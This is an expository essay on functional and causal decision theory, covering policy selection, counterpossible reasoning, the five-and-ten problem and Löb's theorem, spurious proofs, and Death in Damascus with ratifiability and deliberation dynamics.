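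In other problems, the answer for one input does depend on the answer for another. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and must then say "left" or "right". A perfect predictor knows what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her $100 if the two answers differ. To rate "left" after seeing heads, she needs to know what she would say after tails. If she runs FDT for tails to find out, that computation requires the answer for heads, and neither ever finishes. If she guesses instead, she may lose the money. For example, if she thinks she has a 60% chance of saying "left" after either result, "right" looks better both times, so her two answers are the same.

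She can avoid this by choosing a whole policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer this version, and Arbital writes it as

Q(s) = (argmax over π in Π of Σ U(o) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o))(s)

Here, s is what the agent observes, π is a policy, Π is the set of policies, o is an outcome, and Q is the agent's algorithm. The corner marks turn "Q = π" into a named sentence, as the underlining does in the 2017 formula, and P(… ▷ o) is the probability of o if that sentence were true. The agent finds the best policy and then applies it to s. In the coin game there are four policies. The two that give different answers for heads and tails earn $100, and the other two earn nothing. The agent needs only a fixed tie-breaking rule to choose one of the winning policies, and then uses that policy whichever way the coin lands.

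Choosing a policy doesn't make the procedure run forever if there are finitely many actions and possible observations. But the number of policies grows quickly. Two actions and ten possible observations give 1,024 policies.

### Choosing among other functions

Yudkowsky and Soares also considered a variant called FDT′, in which the agent considers what would happen if she used a different function, rather than if her own function had a different output. Let d be the function the agent actually computes, and let F be a set of functions that doesn't include d. For each function f in F, the agent works out how well she would do if she used f instead of d. She then does whatever the best f would do.

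This removes the self-reference, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject it because Newcomb's predictor predicts the output of d. Suppose F contains one function that always returns "one box" and another that always returns "two boxes". If the agent imagines switching to either function while the prediction of d stays the same, the contents of box B don't change. The function that returns "two boxes" then earns $1,000 more, so FDT′ gives the same answer as CDT. To get FDT's answer, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts the output of f instead, which again means asking what would follow if d had an output that it doesn't have.

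Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't suppose something that might have been true, such as that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Kocurek develops a similar idea, in which "the agent's algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm she has in the situation she imagines, just as "the tallest person in the room" refers to different people in different rooms. An agent can then suppose that her algorithm returns "two boxes" without supposing anything impossible, because she might have had a different algorithm. The predictor would have studied that algorithm, so the prediction changes too. In FDT′, by contrast, the predictor has studied d no matter which function the agent imagines using.

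Kocurek argues that this reading gives the verdicts FDT's supporters want, and that it suits most people, who don't know exactly how they make decisions. But it doesn't help an agent who is certain which function she is computing and that she would be computing it whatever it returned. Kocurek notes that an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be in this position.

### Searching for the best policy

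FDT can also be restated as an ordinary search. A programmer writes the environment as a program that takes a policy and returns a payoff, and then looks for the policy with the highest payoff:

best policy = argmax over policies of Env(policy)

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the environment could be

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    action = policy()
    box_b = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
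    return box_b + (1000 if action == "two boxes" else 0)

def search(env, policies):
    return max(policies, key=env)
```

Suppose the list of policies contains one that always returns "one box" and another that always returns "two boxes". The environment returns $1,000,000 for the first and $1,000 for the second, so the search selects one-boxing. Neither program calls itself or needs a variable named after its own output.

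However, the environment assumes that the predictor runs the same policy that the search is currently rating. If the agent facing the boxes is herself running the search, an accurate predictor has to predict what the search will select. A literal-minded programmer might therefore change the prediction line to

```
    prediction = search(newcomb, policies)()
```

To rate the first policy, the search now has to run newcomb, which starts a second search. That search also has to rate the first policy, so it starts a third, and none of them finishes.

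The predictor might avoid the loop by working out what the search will select without running it. The prediction would then be the same for every policy on the list. If it were "one box", one-boxing would earn $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the search would select two-boxing and the prediction would be wrong. If it were "two boxes", one-boxing would earn $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so the search would again select two-boxing and the prediction would be right. The only accurate prediction is therefore "two boxes", which is also the only solution to the equation of the program that called itself first.

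To get FDT's answer, the programmer has to put back the line `prediction = policy()`. As the search rates each policy, this line treats that policy as the one the search will select, which is true of only one policy on the list. The original formula contains the same assumption as an arrow from FDT's output to the prediction, and the restatement moves that arrow into the code for the environment.

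The line needs no such assumption if the programmer runs the search before the predictor arrives and then installs the winning policy in the agent. The predictor examines the installed policy, so the prediction depends on which policy the programmer chose. CDT and FDT therefore recommend the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would willingly bind herself to take one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. The two theories' recommendations differ only if the search runs after the predictor has left.

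## Can a procedure reason about what would follow if it chose differently?

A deterministic procedure returns one output for a given input. To rate its options, it has to work out what would follow from outputs that it will never return. FDT's formula refers to these outputs by name, so the calculation can finish, but a name doesn't determine what would follow if the procedure returned an output that it can't return.

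The agent in the last section who concluded that A6 must be worth at least 7 comes from an example by Gary Drescher, whose forum comment prompted Yudkowsky to write *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. In its general form, the options A1 to An are worth 1 to n, and supposing that she takes any option other than An leads to a contradiction. With n = 7, these three statements can't all be true:

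- A6 is worth 6 and A7 is worth 7.
- She never takes an option if she knows of a better one.
- She takes A6.

If she keeps the values fixed, she has to imagine that she fails to maximise, and she rates A6 correctly at 6. If she keeps her maximising fixed, she has to imagine that A6 is worth at least 7. If she keeps both fixed, she can derive anything, including that A6 is worth a million, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. Logic establishes that the statements can't all be true, but it doesn't determine which one to give up. Drescher argued that reasoning about options always needs a rule for what to hold fixed, and that different rules give "if" different meanings.

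*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the same difficulty for any deterministic procedure in a deterministic world. Given the procedure's code and input, saying that it returns a different output from its actual one contradicts arithmetic. A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a counterpossible. Examples are conditionals that begin "if 2 + 2 were 5", or "if my function returned 'two boxes'" when the function returns "one box".

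### The five-and-ten problem

A programmer might try to avoid vague talk of what "would" happen by building an agent that relies only on proofs. In mathematics, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Mathematicians therefore call a statement like "if 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" vacuously true. This convention is harmless in ordinary mathematics, but it can mislead an agent that uses such conditionals to compare its options.

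In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the world and the agent as two short programs, U and A:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5

A():
    search, up to some limit, for a proof of
        "(if A() = 5, then U() = x) and (if A() = 10, then U() = y)"
        with x and y each 0, 5 or 10
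    if the search finds such a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The programs can refer to each other's text by quining. U returns whatever A returns. The agent A takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 earns more. If the search limit is high enough, A finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that none could exist.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems with enough arithmetic to reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let □S stand for "the system has a proof of S". Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence S,

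if the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it already proves, even though the implication looks trivial because a good system proves only true sentences. If S is "0 = 1", □S → S means that the system is consistent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that this case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

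The proof uses the construction behind Gödel's self-referring sentences. Suppose the system proves □S → S. The construction supplies a sentence D that the system can prove equivalent to □D → S, or "if D has a proof, then S".

1. Suppose D has a proof. Then □D → S has one too, because the system proves the two equivalent.
2. The system can check a proof of D, so if D has a proof, □D also has one.
3. From □D → S and □D, the system derives S. So if D has a proof, S has one. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □D → □S.
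4. By assumption it also proves □S → S, so it proves □D → S.
5. That sentence is equivalent to D, so the system proves D.
6. It can check this proof, so it proves □D. With step 4, it proves S.

By Löb's theorem, "this sentence has a proof," a close relative of the Truth Teller, is provable and therefore true, although it seems that it could just as well be false and unprovable. The theorem applies because the system can prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true.

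### Why the agent takes $5

Let S be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0." To apply Löb's theorem, we need to show that if S has a proof, S is true.

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent's search can reach. In S, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and A returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.

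These steps use only the text of the two programs, so they can be carried out in the formal system. The system therefore proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Because the agent's search has a limit, the full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives this version from the system's ability to check a proof of length ℓ with a proof of length polynomial in ℓ. The same theorem lets two programs cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will. Levine lists the exact increase in proof length as an open problem. A low limit is better than a high one for the five-and-ten agent because the agent takes the $10 by default if the search fails.

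Everything the agent has proved is true. Since A returns 5, "if A returns 10, U returns 0" and "if A returns 10, U returns 10" are both vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious because it gives the $10 a low value only because the agent takes the $5. Further thought doesn't correct the error, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never observes the result. Its program is well formed and halts with one answer, but the answer is unjustified.

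cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gives a similar example with a hostile source of proofs. The agent receives a proof as input and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it works out what to do by its own means. The source can supply a valid proof in favour of a bad action, because the agent's response to the proof helps to make its conclusion true. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help.

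### Controlling the order of the search

In Demski and Garrabrant's program, a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. They also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes the action favoured by the first proof it finds. This agent takes the $10, because it can prove in a few steps from the text of U that taking the $5 earns 5 and taking the $10 earns 10.

This works only because U is simple. Suppose U instead runs a long calculation that always returns the agent's choice. A direct proof has to follow the whole calculation, so it gets longer as U becomes more complicated. A spurious proof can rely on the agent's own search instead, so it hardly gets longer. If U is complicated enough, the agent will find the spurious proof first.

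Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each policy in turn to see whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A returns this policy, this outcome follows." It returns the first policy that passes.

In the five-and-ten problem, this algorithm starts with the $10 outcome. If there were a proof that taking the $5 earns $10, the agent would take the $5 and earn $5, so the proved sentence would be false. Assuming the system proves only true sentences, no such proof exists. There is a proof that taking the $10 earns $10, so the agent takes the $10. The agent acts on a conditional about the action it takes, so the "if" part is true and the conditional can't be vacuous. The earlier agent relied partly on a conditional about the action it rejected.

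This algorithm also doesn't need a graph showing which parts of the world depend on its output, because it derives those dependencies from the world's code through its proofs. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who runs the agent's code, there is no proof that either action earns $1,001,000, because the agent would act on such a proof and make its conclusion false. There is a proof that taking one box earns $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

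However, the algorithm has to determine whether a proof exists, and no program can do this in every case. Soares and Fallenstein therefore offer the algorithm as a definition of the best choice, not as a program to run. It can also miss a good policy if the system is too weak to prove what the policy achieves, or if the outcome depends on chance.

The algorithm can go wrong when it rates another agent's options. Suppose High, Med and Low earn 3, 2 and 1, and the other agent is a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, it earns 3." If the algorithm checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent with options, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify.

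### Acting against proofs of one's own action

An agent can protect itself from spurious proofs with a rule known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose an agent with this rule had a proof that taking the $10 earns $0. The text of U also gives a proof that taking the $10 earns $10. Together, these prove that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would find the proof that it won't take the $10 and then take it, earning $10 and making the first proof's conclusion false. A system that proves only true sentences therefore has no proof that taking the $10 earns $0, as long as the agent searches far enough for proofs about its own actions.

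In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied simple agents of this kind that live in a predictable universe and search for proofs in a simple order they know. For these agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has a similar safeguard in how it rates its options. If arithmetic proved that the algorithm would never return a certain policy, it would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. The algorithm would then return that policy, unless it had already found another that achieves the same outcome.

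The rule's drawback is that it commits the agent to doing something absurd if it ever proves that it won't. If a bug in the proof checker, like the one in Lean's kernel, made it accept a false proof that the agent won't step off a roof, the agent would step off. The rule also stops a sound agent from proving in advance what it won't do, even if such a proof would help it plan. The rule is designed for agents that act on proofs, while most decisions depend on probabilities.

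### Leaving some uncertainty

Another idea is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares show how this can fail for EDT by adding a small risk to their choice between $1 and $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Her uncertainty lets her calculate a value for taking the $100, but if she believes that she almost always takes the $1, she gets the value wrong. Taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray has hit her, so she expects a net loss of $900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

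Demski and Garrabrant consider forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it faces many similar choices, it will learn that taking $10 earns $10. But a random act may have different consequences from a settled policy. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, but won't hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. If the agent learns about theft only from its random thefts, stealing will look better than it is.

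### Cutting the output off from its causes

The surgery that TDT and FDT perform on the agent's model also solves the five-and-ten problem. Setting her output to 10 makes U return 10, and setting it to 5 makes U return 5, so she takes the $10.

Surgery on a causal graph works well for physical causes because each arrow stands for a separate mechanism. An engineer can disconnect a thermostat from a heater without changing how the heater warms the room. Arithmetical facts can't be disconnected like this. If we cross out "6288 + 1048 = 7336", the axioms still imply it, and suspending an axiom to prevent this would leave many other sums without proofs too. Similarly, if an agent's code implies that it returns 5, a model in which it returns 10 contains a contradiction unless something blocks the inference from the code. FDT's graph blocks it, but then someone has to decide which other facts the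 supposed output changes.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should make the opponent's action depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. To draw it, someone has to recognise the agent's algorithm inside the opponent, where it may be disguised or written in another programming language. A program that relies on a rough model of the agent, for example, may also be correlated with the agent's algorithm without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether it is meaningful to ask what would follow if a deterministic algorithm produced an output that it cannot produce.

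### Is there a fact about impossible outputs?

Critics of FDT argue that nothing could make such a graph correct. The standard theories of conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, count every counterpossible as true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, but the standard theories count it as true too.

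Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT fails if its suppositions work like those in a proof by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that box B is both empty and full. Schwarz adds that it would also imply that the box contains a round square.

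Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. If she supposes that a false sum is true, she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. She would then be certain of the axioms and of something that contradicts them, which breaks the rules of probability. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed about other problems. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If she imagines that it returns A in the first, should she assume that it still returns B′ in the second? If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

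Huang and Wen's logic shows that counterpossibles needn't all be true. They keep classical logic for suppositions such as "gold has atomic number 50", which they regard as metaphysically impossible but not contradictory. For contradictions, they use "anti-logical" worlds, in which any combination of sentences may be true. The logic therefore allows "if the function returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" to be true and "if the function returned 'two boxes', box B would be full" to be false, but it equally allows the reverse. It gives FDT a consistent way to write down its suppositions, but it gives an agent no way to determine which ones to accept.

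The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Taken literally, under the usual rules of arithmetic, it implies that 0 doesn't equal 0. Addition might instead have an exception for this one pair of numbers, or the plus sign might stand for a different operation. The numeral 1048 might name another number, or the numerals on the right of the equals sign might be in base 16. In the last three cases, the notation has changed but the arithmetic hasn't. Supposing that FDT has a different output is ambiguous in the same way.

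The essay suggests that FDT might be able to use the contradictions. Supposing that FDT returns a particular output leads to a contradiction only if FDT doesn't return it, so an agent could discard every option that leads to one. The essay says this probably won't work. A serious problem is that the test would approve whatever the agent was going to do anyway. For the five-and-ten agent, supposing that A returns 10 leads to a contradiction and supposing that A returns 5 doesn't, so the test would favour the $5.

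*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* applies the objection to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's algorithm is presumably not identical to the agent's. Suppose the agent's algorithm in fact returns "one box". The paper argues that no fact settles whether the predictor's algorithm would have returned "two boxes" if the agent's had, impossibly, returned "two boxes". It concludes that FDT gives no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

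It also quotes a 2019 argument by the philosopher William MacAskill that no objective fact determines whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The calculators run different algorithms if the foreign minus sign means "negative", but the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive". If we try to avoid the problem by saying that any processes with matching inputs and outputs run the same algorithm, part of the US economy might happen to match FDT. Supposing that FDT gave a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too.

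### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a version of Yudkowsky's calculator example. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can expect another to show the same answer, even if humans built one and aliens built the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

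MacAskill's foreign calculator doesn't undermine this inference, since anyone who knows its notation can work out what it will show. But a reliable inference isn't enough for FDT, which disregards the inference from the agent's act to her lesion in the smoking example. From the calculator example, we can learn what to expect once we know the sum, but not what would happen if the sum were different.

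The reply works best when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's code on the same input. Whatever it means to suppose that the function returns "two boxes", supposing that the same function returns "one box" in the predictor's copy would add a further contradiction. The reply gives no rule for how far the prediction should change when the predictor has only a rough model of the agent.

### Uncertainty about arithmetic

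Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be impossible. For example, a student who hurriedly adds 6288 and 1048 and correctly gets 7336 might still give a 10% chance to 7236, in case she carried a 1 by mistake. She can sensibly expect that if the answer is 7236, two calculators will both show it.

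Logical induction now provides a precise theory of this kind of uncertainty. As Levine explains, a reasoner assigns prices to sentences of arithmetic as if they were shares, while a slow process of deduction reveals which ones are theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use such prices to estimate what another program will do before proving it.

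But the student is considering an answer that may be correct, as far as she knows. Once she has checked the sum, she no longer needs to consider "if the answer is 7236", whereas an FDT agent is supposed to be able to consider "two boxes" even when it is certain that it will return "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no definition of probabilities conditional on a logical sentence known to be false.

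Conditional probabilities also bring back the correlations that FDT is meant to ignore. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a predictor who checks only for a gene that is correlated with taking both boxes, like the earlier predictor who looked only at eye colour. A rule based on conditional probabilities would wrongly recommend taking one box, because that output would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene.

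Restricting the rule to correlations between algorithms doesn't solve this problem. In the critique's example, a lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm detects it, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is now correlated with the algorithm's, so under the restricted rule she should not smoke. Uncertainty about arithmetic makes it possible to reason about an unknown output, but FDT still needs a way to distinguish dependence from correlation.

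### Does causal decision theory share the problem?

Defenders of FDT also argue that CDT depends on dubious suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing, but that would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

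Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT is underspecified too. Its graph treats the agent's act as a single variable, but many transistors produce a real machine's act. If some choices need more computation and might overheat the machine, it isn't obvious how to cut the act off from its causes while keeping this side effect. The foundations of Pearl's method are also still under discussion. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl restricts the method to causally deterministic domains, partly because he thinks counterfactuals can't be defined without determinism. In such a domain, a different act requires either a different past or a break in the usual causal laws, so CDT also needs a rule for what to hold fixed.

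Schwarz denies that this puts the two theories in the same position. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, she can imagine that her decision function returns "one box", so she doesn't have to imagine that it returns "two boxes" while her body does something else. On his view, what she imagines is an ordinary possibility, because she might have been a different sort of chooser.

A further difference favours CDT. An experimenter can test a causal graph by moving a switch and watching what changes, but nobody can change the sum of 6288 and 1048 to see what the calculators display. An experimenter could install a different program in both the agent and the predictor, but that would test the effect of changing the program, not what would happen if the same program had a different output.

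The comparison is closer if the predictor has run an exact copy of the agent's code. When evaluating the choice to take one box, CDT holds the prediction of "two boxes" fixed. This is a contradiction if the agent and the copy still run the same function on the same input without error. A defender of CDT can avoid it by supposing that the agent's code changed slightly after the predictor copied it, which is strange but logically possible. This doesn't work for FDT, because such a change would leave the prediction as it was, and FDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

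## What if knowing one's choice changes which choice is best?

CDT's formula refers to neither the agent's decision procedure nor its output. But an agent has beliefs about what she will do, and if a reliable predictor has forecast her choice, those beliefs affect what she expects the predictor to have done. This doesn't change CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, but in some other problems the best act depends on which act the agent expects to choose.

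### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the standard example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death there, because Death works from an appointment book that listed Aleppo. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the trip costs money. Death made his prediction the day before, never errs and can't change his plan.

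Suppose that survival is worth 1, dying is worth 0 and the trip to Aleppo costs 0.1. Let p be the probability the agent gives to going to Aleppo. She trusts Death's prediction, so p is also her probability that Death is waiting there. CDT holds this probability fixed when comparing the two acts:

staying: p

going: (1 − p) − 0.1 = 0.9 − p

If she is certain that she will stay, p is 0, so staying is worth 0 and going is worth 0.9. If she is certain that she will go, p is 1, so staying is worth 1 and going is worth −0.1. Whichever act she is certain of, CDT recommends the other. The two acts have the same value only at p = 0.45, where both are worth 0.45. As with the Liar, whose equation had the solution 1/2, a solution exists only if we allow values between 0 and 1.

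With EDT and FDT, the recommendation doesn't reverse here. An agent who follows either theory supposes, for each option, that Death predicted it. Going is then worth −0.1 and staying is worth 0, so she stays in Damascus, where she dies but avoids the cost of the trip.

*Death in Damascus*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the dilemma can send some decision theories into infinite loops. Arbital shows how trying to correct a smaller fault in CDT can create such a loop. Suppose that toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, makes people fonder of cats. An agent who thinks she has a 10% chance of being infected meets a cat that a vet has certified as healthy. Petting it can't infect her, but it would be evidence that she is infected, raising the probability to 20%. Being free of the infection is worth $100 to her, and petting the cat is worth $1.

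CDT uses the 10% figure to value petting at $91 and not petting at $90. The advice to pet is right, but an agent who has petted the cat should expect only $81. She might therefore update her beliefs on her current preference and recalculate, repeating this until nothing changes. In the cat case, the new values are $81 and $80, so she still prefers petting and the process stops. In Death in Damascus, if each update makes her certain that she will follow her latest preference, the process never stops.

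### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who developed a leading version of EDT, proposed in 1983 that agents should make only ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best when one supposes one has made them. To test an act, the agent supposes that she has decided on it, adopts the beliefs she would then have, and uses them to compare performing the act with performing each alternative. The test separates the decision from the act, since the agent has to imagine deciding on one thing and doing another, perhaps because her hand slips.

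In Newcomb's problem, an agent who decides to take one box should be 99% confident that box B is full. But taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether box B is probably full or probably empty, so two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing isn't. With this test added, EDT agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, about smoking in the lesion example. They describe ratification as a way of setting the agent's initial beliefs. It lowers her probability of taking one box to 0, which leaves EDT with only one option to consider.

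Neither act in Death in Damascus passes Jeffrey's ratifiability test. If the agent has decided to stay, going is better by 0.9, and if she has decided to go, staying is better by 1.1.

The test can also accept too much. Suppose an agent may open one of two closed boxes. A perfect predictor puts $100 in the left box if it expects her to open that one, or $1 in the right box if it expects her to open that one, and leaves the other box empty. Opening the left box is ratifiable. But if she has decided on the right box, she will believe that the left one is empty, so opening the right box for $1 is ratifiable too. She needs some further rule to choose the $100.

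Ellery Eells's tickle defence was another attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT. He argued that a lesion could affect a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. She can notice her desire to smoke, the "tickle", before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT no longer advises against it. According to Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, critics have argued that neither ratification nor tickles reconcile the theories. Khan extends a more recent attempt by Simon Huttegger, based on the process of deliberation, to unstable problems.

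### Deliberating in small steps

In 1990 Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent's probabilities for her own acts change gradually. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later used this model to defend CDT in cases like Death in Damascus.

Levinstein and Soares explain why such an agent shouldn't act on her first calculation. If she starts at p = 0.1, staying is worth 0.1 and going is worth 0.8. Because she regards herself as maximising expected utility, this result is evidence that she will go, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. Her first calculation couldn't use this evidence, because the evidence came from its result. She should become more confident, but not immediately certain, that she will perform the act that looks better, and then calculate again.

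A simple rule of this kind adds to p a quarter of the amount by which going is better than staying. Starting from 0.1, p rises to 0.275, then 0.3625, then about 0.406. The distance from 0.45 halves each time, so p converges to 0.45. If the rule instead adds the whole difference, p jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 and back forever. So whether deliberation settles depends on the size of the steps, which CDT's formula doesn't specify.

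At p = 0.45 the agent has no reason to change her beliefs, but she still has to act. Arntzenius holds that CDT then tells her only what to believe about her choice, and is silent about which act is rational. Joyce holds that she may do either, or toss a coin with any bias she likes. Levinstein and Soares assume that she uses a coin whose bias matches her beliefs, partly because Joyce and Arntzenius both permit this. They also argue that her beliefs should be accurate over many such cases. If she gives a 45% probability to leaving each time, she should leave about 45% of the time. (Reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult them, also randomise to avoid contradictions.)

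The coin seems random to her, but Death has foreseen how it will land, so she dies in either city. She also pays for the trip 45% of the time, which makes her average payoff −0.045, when she could have had 0 by always staying. She can work all this out in advance and still value each act at 0.45. Her beliefs are consistent, because CDT values an act by what would happen if she performed it while Death's location stayed the same. But this calculation serves her badly if it leads her to pay to travel to a city where she is certain that Death will be waiting.

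In other cases, the choice depends on where deliberation starts. Let p now be the probability that the agent with the two closed boxes gives to opening the left one. According to CDT, opening the left box is worth 100p dollars and opening the right box is worth 1 − p dollars, so the values are equal at p = 1/101. If she starts above this, she becomes increasingly confident of opening the left box and ends up with $100. If she starts below it, she moves towards the right box and ends up with $1, although nothing about the boxes or the predictor justifies the difference.

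### A coin that Death can't predict

In 2014 Arif Ahmed changed the problem by adding a coin whose result even Death can't predict. For a small fee, the agent can let this coin decide where she goes. Wherever Death is, she then has a 1/2 chance of avoiding him. With the numbers above and a fee of 0.01, using the coin is worth 0.5 for the chance of survival, minus 0.05 for the 50% chance of paying for the trip, minus the fee, which comes to 0.44.

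If deliberation has settled at p = 0.45, staying and going are each worth 0.45 under CDT, so the agent rejects the coin. *Dicing with death*, a discussion of Ahmed's case, makes the same point about an agent who is completely undecided. She gives herself a 50% chance of survival in either city, so she has no reason to pay for a coin that offers the same chance. Yet everyone who refuses the coin dies, while about half of those who use it live. EDT and FDT recommend the coin because they compare its 0.44 with the 0 she would get by staying.

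A defender of CDT can say, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent should consider only what her act can affect. That reply is harder to accept in Ahmed's case, because every agent could have bought a 1/2 chance of survival, wherever Death was waiting. In Newcomb's problem, an agent never had access to the million if the predictor expected her to take both boxes. Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT's account of how the world depends on a decision is too narrow.

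### When certainty confirms itself

In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent who is certain she will do one act has a reason to do the other. EDT has the opposite problem, as with the agent who took $1 instead of $100 because she was certain she would take the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT leaves out acts with probability 0 to avoid dividing by zero, so an EDT agent who is certain of either choice in Newcomb's problem makes that choice.

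Her belief is accurate in either case, because it makes itself true. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this observation to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who noted in 1977 that extreme beliefs about her own acts could make such an agent do anything, whatever she knows about the world. This resembles the Truth Teller, much as CDT's reversals in Death in Damascus resemble the Liar.

A defender of EDT can deny that conditional probabilities have to be defined as ratios of unconditional ones. An agent can believe that box B is probably empty if she takes both boxes, even when she is certain that she won't take both. She can then calculate a value for every option, but she needs some basis for that conditional belief other than the ratio.

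Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a difficulty in how the agent forms her beliefs. If P, her initial set of probabilities, covers her own acts, it must include probabilities for statements about what EDT returns when its input is P. To predict her acts accurately, she may therefore need to find a P that agrees with the result of a calculation based on P. They suggest this might require a procedure like Jeffrey's ratification.

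### Should an agent predict her present choice?

Spohn concluded that an agent should assign no probabilities to the options she is currently choosing between. This ban is narrower than Gaifman's, which excluded all reasons that refer to one's own choosing. Spohn gave two main arguments for his ban.

One argument against an agent assigning probabilities to her own acts is that these probabilities don't affect her choice. She chooses the act she likes best, and how much she likes an act depends on what she thinks would result from it, not on how likely she is to perform it. Her choices and preferences would therefore not reveal a probability for the act.

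The other argument is about betting. We usually measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she will bet on it. But suppose we offer an agent a bet that she will stay in tonight. She accepts and stays in if the prize is large enough to make staying in her best option, and otherwise she refuses. The odds don't matter to her, because she can make sure she wins.

People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter." Spohn interprets this as a prediction about the situations the speaker will face. The speaker thinks it unlikely that the temperature will rise above 20°C, or that someone will offer her 1,000 marks to wear shorts. Once she has to decide whether to put them on, the prediction is out of place.

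Isaac Levi defended a similar view, often summed up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". He argued that if an agent is certain she won't take an option, she can't treat it as one she is choosing between.

The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, but the probabilities could still exist. Offering someone a bet on her own act changes the value of the act, just as a thermometer that heats a small cup of water changes the temperature it is meant to measure. The water still had a temperature before the thermometer went in. Similarly, people who know her well can estimate what she will do, and she has access to most of the same evidence.

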